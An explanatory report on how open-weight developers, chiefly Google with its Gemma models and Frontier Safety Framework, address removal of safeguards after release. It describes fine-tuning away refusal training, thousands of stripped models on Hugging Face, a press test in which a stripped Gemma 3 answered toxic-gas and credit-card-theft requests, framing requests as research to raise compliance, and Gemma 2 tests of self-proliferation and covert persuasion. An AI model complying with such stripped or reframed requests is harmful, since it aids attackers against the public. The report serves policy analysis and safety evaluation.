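# How Google, NVIDIA, Mistral and Chinese Open-Weight Developers Address Modification of Their Models

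## What happens to a model's safeguards once anyone can change its weights?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using enormous quantities of text. The weights then determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

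Some companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model through a chat window or an API, which lets customers' software send it requests. Others put the file on the internet for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Google does this with its Gemma models, NVIDIA with Nemotron, and the French company Mistral with many of its models. So do three Chinese companies: Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek with its models of the same name, and Zhipu, which is called Z.ai abroad, with GLM. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing, and the developer will probably never know.

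Most developers of these models withhold the training data and code, though people often call the models open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for policymakers. Publishing the weights still has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a university or small firm can build on a released one without paying for that training. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which needs open weights for some of its safety research, adds that users can depend on them because no provider can alter or retire the model. This also creates the safety problem, because the provider cannot fix or withdraw a model that proves unsafe.

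A common way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen data. A law firm might use contracts, or a university might use text in a language that the developer neglected. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in a 2024 report on open weights that fine-tuning takes far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. People also merge several models into one, or shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service on their own platforms, where they keep the weights and can keep their filters on. When people fine-tune downloaded weights, they choose the data and nobody else checks it.

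### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, two kinds of safeguard may stop it from answering. The developer may have trained the model on many such requests paired with refusals, which stores the tendency to refuse in the weights. Or the developer may run separate software around the model, with one filter that screens requests before the model receives them, another that screens replies, and monitoring that flags accounts with suspicious patterns of use. Companies that sell access through an API generally use both.

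The surrounding software runs on the developer's servers, so it stays behind when the weights go out. A developer can package a filter with the download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think this worth doing, since it prevents accidents, puts off unsophisticated users and gives other developers something to build on. But anyone with the weights can switch it off, and they conclude that once the weights are public, safety training is the only protection that still applies. (The authors come from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and from Zhipu itself.)

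Further training can weaken or undo a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes the early experiments. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta for less than $200 of computing. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so a firm adapting a model to its own business can damage the safeguards unintentionally. These experiments used older models, and larger models cost more to modify. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so they expect the danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

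That barrier offers limited protection because only one group has to get over it. Once a capable team strips the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users can download it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing weights, held more than 6,500 models with labels that mean someone has removed the safeguards. That figure counts uploads, not how many people use the models or for what. The maker of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that a model without refusals is just an answering machine, with no particular purpose built in. The site's policy bans models designed for cyberattacks, but it is debatable whether this covers models that are merely unrestricted. In October, Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had advertised for attacks, while similar ones stayed up.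 NVIDIA, itself a publisher of open weights, has bought the site.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed or removed. Users find wordings that get past refusals, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* includes an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Closed and open-weight models differ greatly in what the developer can do afterward.

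### What a developer can still do after release

If a developer serves a model through an API and someone publishes a trick that makes it give dangerous answers, the developer can add a filter for the trick the same day, close the accounts that used it, and later switch every customer to a retrained version at once. If the developer can't fix the problem, it can withdraw the model.

If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. People who like the flaw will keep the old version, and so will many who never hear of the correction. The developer cannot see who is using the model or what they are doing with it. It can ask a hosting site to remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. Sometimes there is no hosting site to ask. NTIA gives the example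 of Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. AISI wrote in July 2026 that developers who release weights lose these options permanently.

### What a test of stripped models found

In *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, gives figures on how removing safeguards affects a model's behaviour. The group put almost 2,500 prompts, drawn from real terrorist uses, to 27 leading models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were versions that outsiders had already stripped of their safeguards and posted for download.

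The test was easy for a model to pass. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the testers tried to trick the model only by varying the stated reason for asking. They covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. Still, about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily turns up. Models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they first refused but then supplied the material anyway. When the testers presented the same request as research, the share of answers that complied rose from 17 to 42 percent.

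The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

Among the unmodified models, whether the weights were public did not determine the safety ranking. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, ranked safest together with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two Mistral models ranked at the bottom alongside the two stripped models. A developer's work on refusals therefore matters for the model as released, and open-weight developers can do that work as well as anyone. It matters much less once someone else modifies the model.

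Two stripped models are a small sample, and the group's announcement gives no separate scores for the original models that outsiders modified. The fairest comparison available is with the whole set, in which 43 percent of responses were not full refusals. A model that complies may also give bad advice, since removing safeguards can damage its other abilities. The group also campaigns on this subject, although it says it does not want a ban on open models and would rather see action on testing and distribution.

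Experts also disagree about how much any of this helps an attacker. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the researcher Rueben Dass says would-be terrorists can already find bomb-making information online easily, and he doubts that AI will make their attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that a determined person will find most of it, but he argues that AI makes the process faster and easier, and that having a coach is different from having a manual. The benchmark cannot settle this dispute because it measures what models provide, and nobody in it tried to act on the answers.

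### Rules written for models that stay at home

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. It typically names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and sets a level at which each becomes unacceptable without protection. The developer promises to test for that level and to respond if a model reaches it by adding filters, tightening security, restricting access or withholding the model. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to make parts of them law.

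Many of the promised measures work only while the developer controls the model. Tse and colleagues examined where an existing framework, written by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, fails for open-weight models. For models of moderate risk, the framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. Developers can't enforce any of these measures on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-equipped outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning. They also conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because it lacks these external safeguards.

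The usual reply concerns marginal risk, or the risk a release adds to what people can already do. In 2024, NTIA used a strict version that counted a risk only if it was greater than each of the risks from closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. On that basis, it found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government build up its ability to watch for a change.

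The test is sensible, but as NTIA itself pointed out, evidence of a model's dangers tends to arrive after release, when it is too late to restrict the model. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one. The baseline has also moved since 2024. Writing for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu had released a model with strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

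### Four questions for each developer

Whether a developer has taken modification into account depends on the answers to four questions. The evidence is what the developer has published, so a missing answer does not prove that the company has done nothing internally.

1. Do its published risk rules cover open-weight release? A framework can look thorough and still consist mainly of measures that work only behind an API. The thing to look for is a separate threshold, test or decision procedure for models that the developer will publish.

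2. Does it acknowledge that others can remove the safeguards? Some documents present refusal training as a protection and stop there. A developer that admits the training may not survive has to explain why release is acceptable anyway.

3. Has it published tests of a modified version of its own model? Testing only the released version shows how the model behaves for people who leave it alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities, and Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before release. There is a precedent. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Whether developers can also make safeguards that survive retraining is a separate and harder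 matter.

4. What does it say about the time after release? A licence can forbid harmful uses, but NTIA notes that such terms are hard to enforce, and Tse and colleagues report that they often drop away when people upload modified copies. A developer can still search hosting sites for stripped versions of its model, watch its own API for kinds of abuse that are probably happening elsewhere too, and say in advance whom to contact and what it will do when something goes wrong. Responsibility is the murkiest part. Bengio and colleagues found no clear answer to who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model in order to do harm, which leaves each developer free to write its own answer into the licence.

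## Does Google's Frontier Safety Framework cover the release of open weights?

The framework covers the release of open weights in one clause. Google normally requires strong protection for the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, but it can waive that requirement if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google does not say who makes this judgment or how, and it does not commit to testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm.

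The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds both the closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models. The lab issued no press release for this version, according to the independent review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Instead, it added a note to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

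Version 3.1 seems to be the latest version of the framework. It is the newest of four listed on Google DeepMind's website, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, also found it to be the newest in late September. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the two kinds of threshold in version 3.1.

### Which models get the full assessment

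Google looks for severe risks in four areas. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. The fourth concerns models that could dangerously speed up AI research or undermine human control. Within these areas, Google sets five Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without mitigation. Version 3.1 added two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), one of them for CBRN, to cover abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm.

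Google starts with an "inherent risk assessment" of how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Before a new frontier model is first released outside the company, staff test its abilities against the CCLs. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to give some warning before a model reaches it. Under Google's glossary, any release outside the company is an external deployment, including publishing weights.

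However, the requirement applies to frontier models, which Google defines as models whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models. Gemma may not meet this definition. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, describes Gemma as a lightweight family, and the first Gemma models were small enough to run on a laptop. For models "not on the frontier", Google says only that it "may" carry out a lighter check of features such as origin, size and scores on general benchmarks to determine whether the model needs the full assessment.

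This definition also shifts over time. If a Gemini model reaches a dangerous level this year and a Gemma model matches it two years later, the newest Gemini models will probably be far more capable by then. The Gemma model may therefore not count as frontier, although it is as dangerous as the earlier Gemini model was. Google might well detect the danger with the lighter check, but it hasn't promised to run one.

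### Does the testing include hostile fine-tuning?

Google says its tests use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Scaffolding is software that helps a model do more, for example by giving it tools or making it plan and retry. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. Adding more of either gives testers a better idea of what a skilled user could achieve.

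Fine-tuning could fall under "other augmentations", and Google's testers may well use it, but Google doesn't name it. For an open-weight model, it is the most important augmentation. A model can do badly on a weapons test because it refuses to answer, or because it has seen too little of the relevant science. An outsider with the weights can train away the refusals and then add specialist data.

Elsewhere in the document, in a note on AI research risks, Google accepts the general principle that tests need to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them. It adds that this worry matters less for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to outdo its own efforts. The worry matters a great deal for a published model that could help with weapons, since anyone can work on the model for as long as they like.

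Google's approach therefore relies heavily on the tests. If a model tests below every CCL and TCL, Google considers its risk acceptable for deployment, whether the weights are open or closed. If the tests miss something, Google cannot correct the mistake after releasing the weights.

### What happens when a model reaches a level

Google divides mitigations into two kinds. Security mitigations stop people from stealing the weights or tampering with them, and deployment mitigations limit what users can do with the model.

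Google adapted its security levels from those of RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach the CBRN, cyber or manipulation CCL. This level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-government groups, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Google says that releasing or tampering with weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Attackers could then use any dangerous abilities the model has.

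When Google argues for protecting weights against theft, it acknowledges that safeguards can be removed, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to weights it publishes itself. Someone who downloads an official release can do the same things with the weights as a thief could.

The next step is residual risk assessment, where Google estimates how much danger remains after its mitigations. If the model has reached a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that severe risks are down to an acceptable level. Then comes the final decision, which Google calls the risk acceptance determination. For a model that has reached a misuse level, Google sets two conditions:

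- **Deployment:** the deployment mitigations have brought the remaining risk of harm down to an acceptable level.
- **Security:** the weights have the recommended protection, or Google judges their protection adequate for some other reason, or "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Google needs some exception of this kind if it wants the option of publishing such a model, because security can't protect a file that anyone may download. The exception satisfies only the security condition. Publishing weights is an external deployment, so Google still has to meet the deployment condition before releasing the model.

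The clause has no upper limit. Google repeats it even for its most extreme CCL, a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. For that model, Google recommends Security Level 4 and warns that unrestricted access could be "catastrophic" without effective defences. Read literally, the clause would still let Google publish the weights if it thought the benefits were greater. Google probably does not intend to do so, but it could have ruled this out in a sentence.

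### Who weighs the benefits, and how?

Google doesn't specify who makes the open-release judgment, writing only "we assess". It refers to "the appropriate governance function" for deployment decisions in general. The one-paragraph section on governance describes a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure with legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name any committees. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a CCL.

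Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian trade press article, that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. Some work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The report is about Gemini, so it doesn't settle who would judge a Gemma release.

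Google also doesn't say how to weigh the benefits of an open release against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, and reasonable people could disagree widely about this. It sets no maximum acceptable risk and doesn't say what to do when the estimates are uncertain. It admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which is fair given the state of the science. But it doesn't promise to publish its reasoning, so outsiders may never be able to check it.

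Google says it aims to inform government authorities when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A release that Google has judged acceptable presumably wouldn't trigger such a notice.

*Beyond the binary*, a proposal from the European think tank CFG, takes a stricter approach. It would sort open-weight releases into tiers according to demonstrated safety and the context of use. Developers could share more capable models under the right conditions but would withhold them where there was a credible threat of misuse. Google would need to say what evidence counts as a demonstration before its own clause could work this way.

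### A worked example: an open model at the CBRN level

Suppose Google trains a model that it hopes to publish, and tests show that the model has reached the CBRN CCL. That means it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm from CBRN weapons on a severe scale. The table shows what would happen, if Google published the weights, to each of the six deployment safeguards it lists as examples.

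| Safeguard | If Google hosts the model | If people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, including refusals | Works unless a user finds a way around it | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Monitoring and analysis | Google can look for suspicious use | Google cannot see private use |
| Account moderation | Google can suspend or close accounts | Users need no account |
| Jailbreak detection and patching | A fix reaches every user | Google can publish a fixed version, but people can keep the old one |
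| User verification | Google can check who gets access | Google could check the first downloaders, but not people who receive copies |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Reports lead to fixes | Reports still arrive, but the fixes have the same limits as patches |

Safety training would be the only remaining safeguard against misuse of the dangerous ability, and a malicious user can remove it. Google might do better to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there would be less to unlock. But if that worked well, the model might never have reached the CBRN level.

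Could Google still meet the deployment condition? It lists five considerations for judging the remaining risk, and four of them offer little help.

Google's example of evidence that safeguards are effective is a test showing that a model refuses often enough, and resists jailbreaks well enough, that attackers are unlikely to get past its protections. Such a test is good evidence for a hosted model but poor evidence for an open one, because an attacker who can retrain the model doesn't need to jailbreak it. Google also tells its assessors that they could consider the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. For a popular open model, this is almost certain to happen, judging by the thousands of models on Hugging Face that have had their safeguards removed.

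The scope of the release also counts against the model. Google says that small, private deployments may carry much less risk than large or public ones, and anyone can download open weights. The history of misuse might slightly favor release if few people had tried to use similar models for weapons. But much of the available evidence would come from hosted services, because private use leaves few records.

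On these four considerations alone, the release would fail any serious assessment. A model that had reached only the lower CBRN level, the TCL, would have a better chance of approval. Google applies the same two conditions at that level, but it judges acceptable risk against a less severe harm, requires no safety case and recommends no particular security level. For a model at the CCL, approval would probably depend on the fifth consideration, what other companies have already released.

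### When a similar model is already public

When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google lets its assessors consider the abilities and safeguards of "other publicly available models". Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It does not use this marginal risk argument to decide whether a model has reached a CCL. For the misuse CCLs, it measures the added harm against a world with no generative AI.

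For example, suppose the expected harm from CBRN attacks would be 100 units a year without generative AI. A rival's open-weight model has already raised it to 110, and publishing Google's model would raise it to 112. Google's model alone would also have raised it from 100 to 112. Google would therefore count an increase of 12 when deciding whether the model had reached the CCL, but only 2 when deciding whether to release it.

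There is a good case for counting only the 2, because if Google held its model back, attackers could use the rival's and the 10 units of harm already added would remain. Researchers and businesses would also lose the benefits of a better model. Google argues, too, that many of its protections do little for society unless other developers adopt them. It treats the comparison as one of several considerations and says only that the marginal risk is "likely low".

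The argument against this is that small increases add up. The next developer can compare its model with Google's and add 2 more units, and so can the one after that. Google made a similar point in 2024, when it told NTIA that developers could unintentionally increase overall risk if they ignored the cumulative effect of their releases. It also warned that companies might publish open models "under a false premise of limited marginal risk", since some abilities are discovered only after wide release.

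Google's wording allows comparison with any publicly available model, so a rival's closed chatbot with weak filters would count. If the rival improved its filters or withdrew the chatbot the following week, the comparison that justified publishing Google's weights would be out of date, but Google could not withdraw them.

The argument also means that careless developers can make it easier for careful ones to justify a release. For example, Google could cite Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers criticised, to argue that its own release would add little to the risk of cyberattacks.

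The comparison with another public model is convincing when that model is also open-weight, is just as capable after hostile fine-tuning, and is already in wide circulation. Google doesn't require any of these conditions. However, its list of deployment considerations for the AI research CCLs omits other public models, so the argument is harder to make where Google expects the gravest consequences.

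### How the clause got there

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, did not contain the exception for open weights, but it already warned that releasing weights may enable safeguard removal. Google promised not to deploy models with critical capabilities without appropriate deployment mitigations. It also said that a model's capabilities included those resulting from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding", and that its deployment mitigations applied to models "and their descendants".

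Google had not yet decided which safeguards each level would need, so it could still allow or prohibit open release. But the footnote on fine-tuning was the sort of commitment that an open-weight model needs. Google removed it in the next version and has not restored it.

Google added the open-release clause in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025. At first it was a comment on the recommended security levels. Google said it might adjust these levels if the benefits of open release outweighed the risks, or if a model was no more capable than other widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

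Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) moved the clause into the rules for accepting risk. Google introduced the conditions there with "for example", which suggested that it might accept a model on other grounds too. The new version also spelled out the marginal risk argument for deployment.

Google changed the security comparison at the same time. It could now recommend less protection if other public models had similar abilities and "weaker security applied". It dropped the previous version's requirement that those models have a record free of demonstrated harm. This removed a useful check on whether the existing models had turned out to be safe, though the change has some logic, since protecting one model achieves little when another with the same ability is easy to steal.

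In version 3.1, Google dropped "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. It also added the risk of unauthorized modification to its discussion of security, and a glossary under which any release outside Google counts as an external deployment. Google kept the clause and extended it to the new TCLs.

### What Google told NTIA in 2024

Google had taken a more cautious line in its submission to NTIA on 27 March 2024, about seven weeks before it published version 1.0 of the framework. It supported open models and argued that the benefits of many of them still significantly outweighed the risks. But it also said that developers would have to meet "a very high safety threshold" before releasing the weights of frontier models. For some future models, it believed there should be "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available".

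Google said that developers cannot take weights back or easily stop malicious fine-tuning, and that it therefore held its open models to a higher standard than its closed ones. These reasons apply directly to the later clause.

It also suggested that a developer could offer its most capable model through a more controlled channel, such as an API, for an extended period without major safety incidents before publishing its weights. Google does something similar with closed models. In September 2026 it kept Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The framework does not require Google to do this before publishing an open-weight model.

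The two documents' different purposes explain some of the contrast. Google was advising a government agency on policy when it offered the waiting period as a possible guideline for the industry, and it never promised to follow it. The framework is also limited to severe risks, and Google says that its other safety practices may lead to stricter measures. Still, the framework is where Google sets out what it will do about its most dangerous models, and no version includes the presumption against release. In 2024 Google said that it released AI systems only when the benefits "significantly" outweighed the risks, whereas the open-release clause requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks.

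In its submission to NTIA, Google said it had adversarially fine-tuned Gemma before release to find the upper limit of the harm the model could do. It said this testing was especially important for open models because bad actors might remove their safety mechanisms in the same way. Google therefore knew how to run this test and why it mattered before it wrote the framework, but no version of the framework requires the test before an open release.

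## What has Google tested and published for Gemma?

Google published its most extensive tests of dangerous abilities in 2024, for Gemma 2. It published one such test for Gemma 3 and none for Gemma 4, although Gemma 4 is far more capable. Google told NTIA in 2024 that it had adversarially fine-tuned the first Gemma, but the safety sections of its four main Gemma reports contain no results from a retrained model.

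The table compares those reports. "Dangerous abilities" here means things like hacking or knowledge useful for weapons, not a tendency to produce offensive text.

| Report | Names the Frontier Safety Framework | Discusses malicious retraining | Results on dangerous abilities | Results from a retrained version | Plans for after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (March 2024) | No, the Framework came later | Yes | None | None | More research on mitigations |
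| Gemma 2 (August 2024) | No | No | CBRN, hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion | None | Contact email, own monitoring |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Once | No | CBRN knowledge | None | Investigating reports, own monitoring |
| Gemma 4 (July 2026) | Once | No | None | None | "Monitoring downstream model usage" |

### Gemma 4 and "the same rigorous safety evaluations"

Google released Gemma 4, still the newest generation, in April 2026. It introduced a laptop-sized version in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*) and released CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, in December (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

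In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind says the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. It lists the kinds of content its policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Some weapons questions would probably fall under dangerous content. But a content test checks whether a model gives a forbidden answer, while a CCL test measures how much the model could help someone trying to cause severe harm.

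Google gives no figures even for the content tests. It says Gemma 4 improved on earlier Gemma models in every category, with "minimal" violations and few unjustified refusals.

Google also says that it did all the testing "without safety filters", meaning that it left out the filters surrounding the model but kept the model's refusal training. The results therefore describe an unmodified downloaded copy, not one whose refusal training has been removed.

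The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), which Google published in July, is almost the same as the model card. In one sentence, Google says it balances development speed with "targeted safety testing" while upholding its Framework commitments. The report gives no CCL results, no CBRN or hacking scores, and no account of a fine-tuned test version. Google also does not say in the report whether it classed Gemma 4 as a frontier model, which would have triggered the Framework's full assessment.

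That sentence cites Google's 2024 announcement of the Framework, although Google had published three newer versions by July 2026. The citation is probably out of date. If Google did mean version 1.0, though, the promise would be stronger than under the current version, because version 1.0 counted the effects of foreseeable fine-tuning among a model's capabilities.

Google has published more for Gemini than for Gemma. Its October 2026 safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon used the Framework's thresholds. The Gemma 4 launch post (April 2026), technical report (July 2026) and model card (updated since July) contain no equivalent assessment. Argon is a much more powerful model, so a longer report makes sense. Google may have assessed Gemma 4 internally, but outsiders can't tell what it found.

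Google used to claim more than equal treatment for Gemma. When it launched the first version, it said in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that it had held Gemma to "a higher bar" than its closed models because developers had fewer ways to limit the harm from open ones, which is still true. Google's tests for Gemini may have become so much stricter that holding Gemma 4 to the same standard in 2026 involves more testing than the higher bar did in 2024, but Google hasn't published enough about Gemma 4 to show this.

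### What Google said and tested in 2024

Google was most candid about modification in its first Gemma report. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma*, wrote that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". They noted that Gemma's terms of use prohibited this, but said open models needed stronger protection against intentional misuse. They also called the release irreversible and said Google might consider longer testing or staggered releases as models became more capable.

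Google said at launch that it had evaluated the first Gemma for CBRN risks, cybersecurity and autonomous replication. The safety results in the report instead cover toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. The report does not mention the adversarial fine-tuning that Google described to NTIA the same month, or give its results.

Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, published results on dangerous abilities. They tested the models' CBRN knowledge with multiple-choice questions and judged it "low", without giving scores. They tested hacking with challenges in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion weights, solved 34 of 76 challenges in the easiest set, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's closed models at the time. The Gemma model solved one of 13 in Google's own set and none of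 13 in another. It also did little better than chance on all but one test of spotting vulnerable code.

They also tested self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to set up copies of AI models on other machines and obtain the resources to keep them running. Gemma 2 failed all ten tasks, including the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet, but it completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps.

Gemma 2 did better at getting along with people. After a role-play, 80 percent of the 100 participants said they had felt a personal connection with it. In another study, researchers secretly instructed the model to get participants to do something risky, and it persuaded 34 percent to click a suspicious link. Gemini 1.5 Pro persuaded 36 percent. But Gemma 2 had almost no success convincing people of false claims, and human persuaders did much better.

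The researchers ran these tests on a version trained to follow instructions, and they don't mention retraining it for harm first. Still, the hacking and self-proliferation scores were low enough to leave a margin for error. Retraining Gemma 2 on hacking examples would probably have improved its hacking ability, but from a low starting point.

Google also publishes a "pre-trained" version of each Gemma model, which has not had the later training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Filtering the training data is the main protection in that version. The reports for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 describe tests of dangerous abilities only on the instruction-trained versions.

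### Why Google tested less for Gemma 3

Google ran a "streamlined set of evaluations" on Gemma 3. It explained in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that thorough testing of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, and that it would save in-depth tests for models that might pose a heightened risk.

This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a score of 60 on a weapons test would be alarming, and a Gemini model scores 30. A Gemma model that is weaker at everything will probably score below 30, so testing it separately may be a waste of time. But if Gemini scores 70 and Google releases it behind filters, the Gemini result no longer shows whether Gemma is below 60. Gemma might score 20 or 65, and it won't have those filters once people download it.

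The shortcut also does not account for fine-tuning. A Gemma model that outsiders retrained on specialist data could do better on some tasks than the Gemini model Google tested.

Google made an exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. It again used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of these hazards, and concluded that this knowledge was low but didn't publish the scores. Removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, so a low result is also useful evidence about a copy of the model with its refusals removed. The test doesn't show what the model could learn from further training, or how well it could guide someone through a practical problem.

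Gemma 4 improved far more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Google's largest model scored 34 percent in the Gemma 2 generation, 42 percent in Gemma 3 and 84 percent in Gemma 4. The rating for competitive programming rose from 110 for Gemma 3 to 2,150 for Gemma 4. Part of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

If better science performance was a reason to test Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge, it was a much stronger reason to test Gemma 4. Google may have done so, but neither the technical report nor the model card includes a result. The results for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 can't show how much Gemma 4 knows, because Gemma 4 is much more capable.

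### Does Gemma add much to what is already available?

In each of its first three Gemma reports, Google argued that releasing the model would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger or more powerful models were already available. This marginal risk argument was convincing for a model as weak as Gemma 1.

Google doesn't repeat it in the Gemma 4 report, though the company could have tried. In June 2026, several larger open-weight models, including ones from Zhipu and DeepSeek, ranked above Gemma 4 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But Zhipu's GLM-5.1 has 744 billion weights, while the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion and needs about 19 gigabytes of memory when compressed. Google suggests in its launch post, *Gemma 4* (2026), that people could even adapt the model on a "gaming GPU", the graphics processor in a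 home computer.

People rate Gemma 4 fairly close to the largest models, which are hard to modify because they need costly hardware. Gemma 4 does not need that hardware, so comparing abilities alone would understate what its release adds for someone with an ordinary budget.

Google keeps one condition that is stricter than the Framework's open-release clause. In the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports, it says it will share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks.

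### The press test of May 2026

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models with their safeguards removed. The Irish Times carried the story as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. A modified version of Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas through a crowded indoor space, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

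The story doesn't say how many prompts the testers tried on Gemma, whether the original Gemma 3 refused the same ones, or whether experts checked that the answers would work. The test therefore confirms that a stripped Gemma 3 will comply with terrible requests but gives little idea of how much it would help an attacker.

Google's own CBRN result is somewhat reassuring about the first request, since a model that knows little about chemical weapons can't explain much about them. It isn't reassuring about the others, because writing malicious code mostly takes ordinary programming skill and the stories take no technical skill. A developer can't rule out such uses by showing that its model lacks specialist knowledge, so it depends heavily on refusals, which people modify models to remove.

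Google replied that this kind of safeguard removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models", its clearest public acknowledgement of the problem since the Gemma 1 report. It added that its open models go through rigorous internal evaluations before launch "to help prevent these kinds of troubling examples". This second claim is less convincing, because evaluating the original model can't prevent someone from changing it later. Evaluations show how a model would behave without safeguards only if the testers remove them first, and Google didn't say whether its testers had done so.

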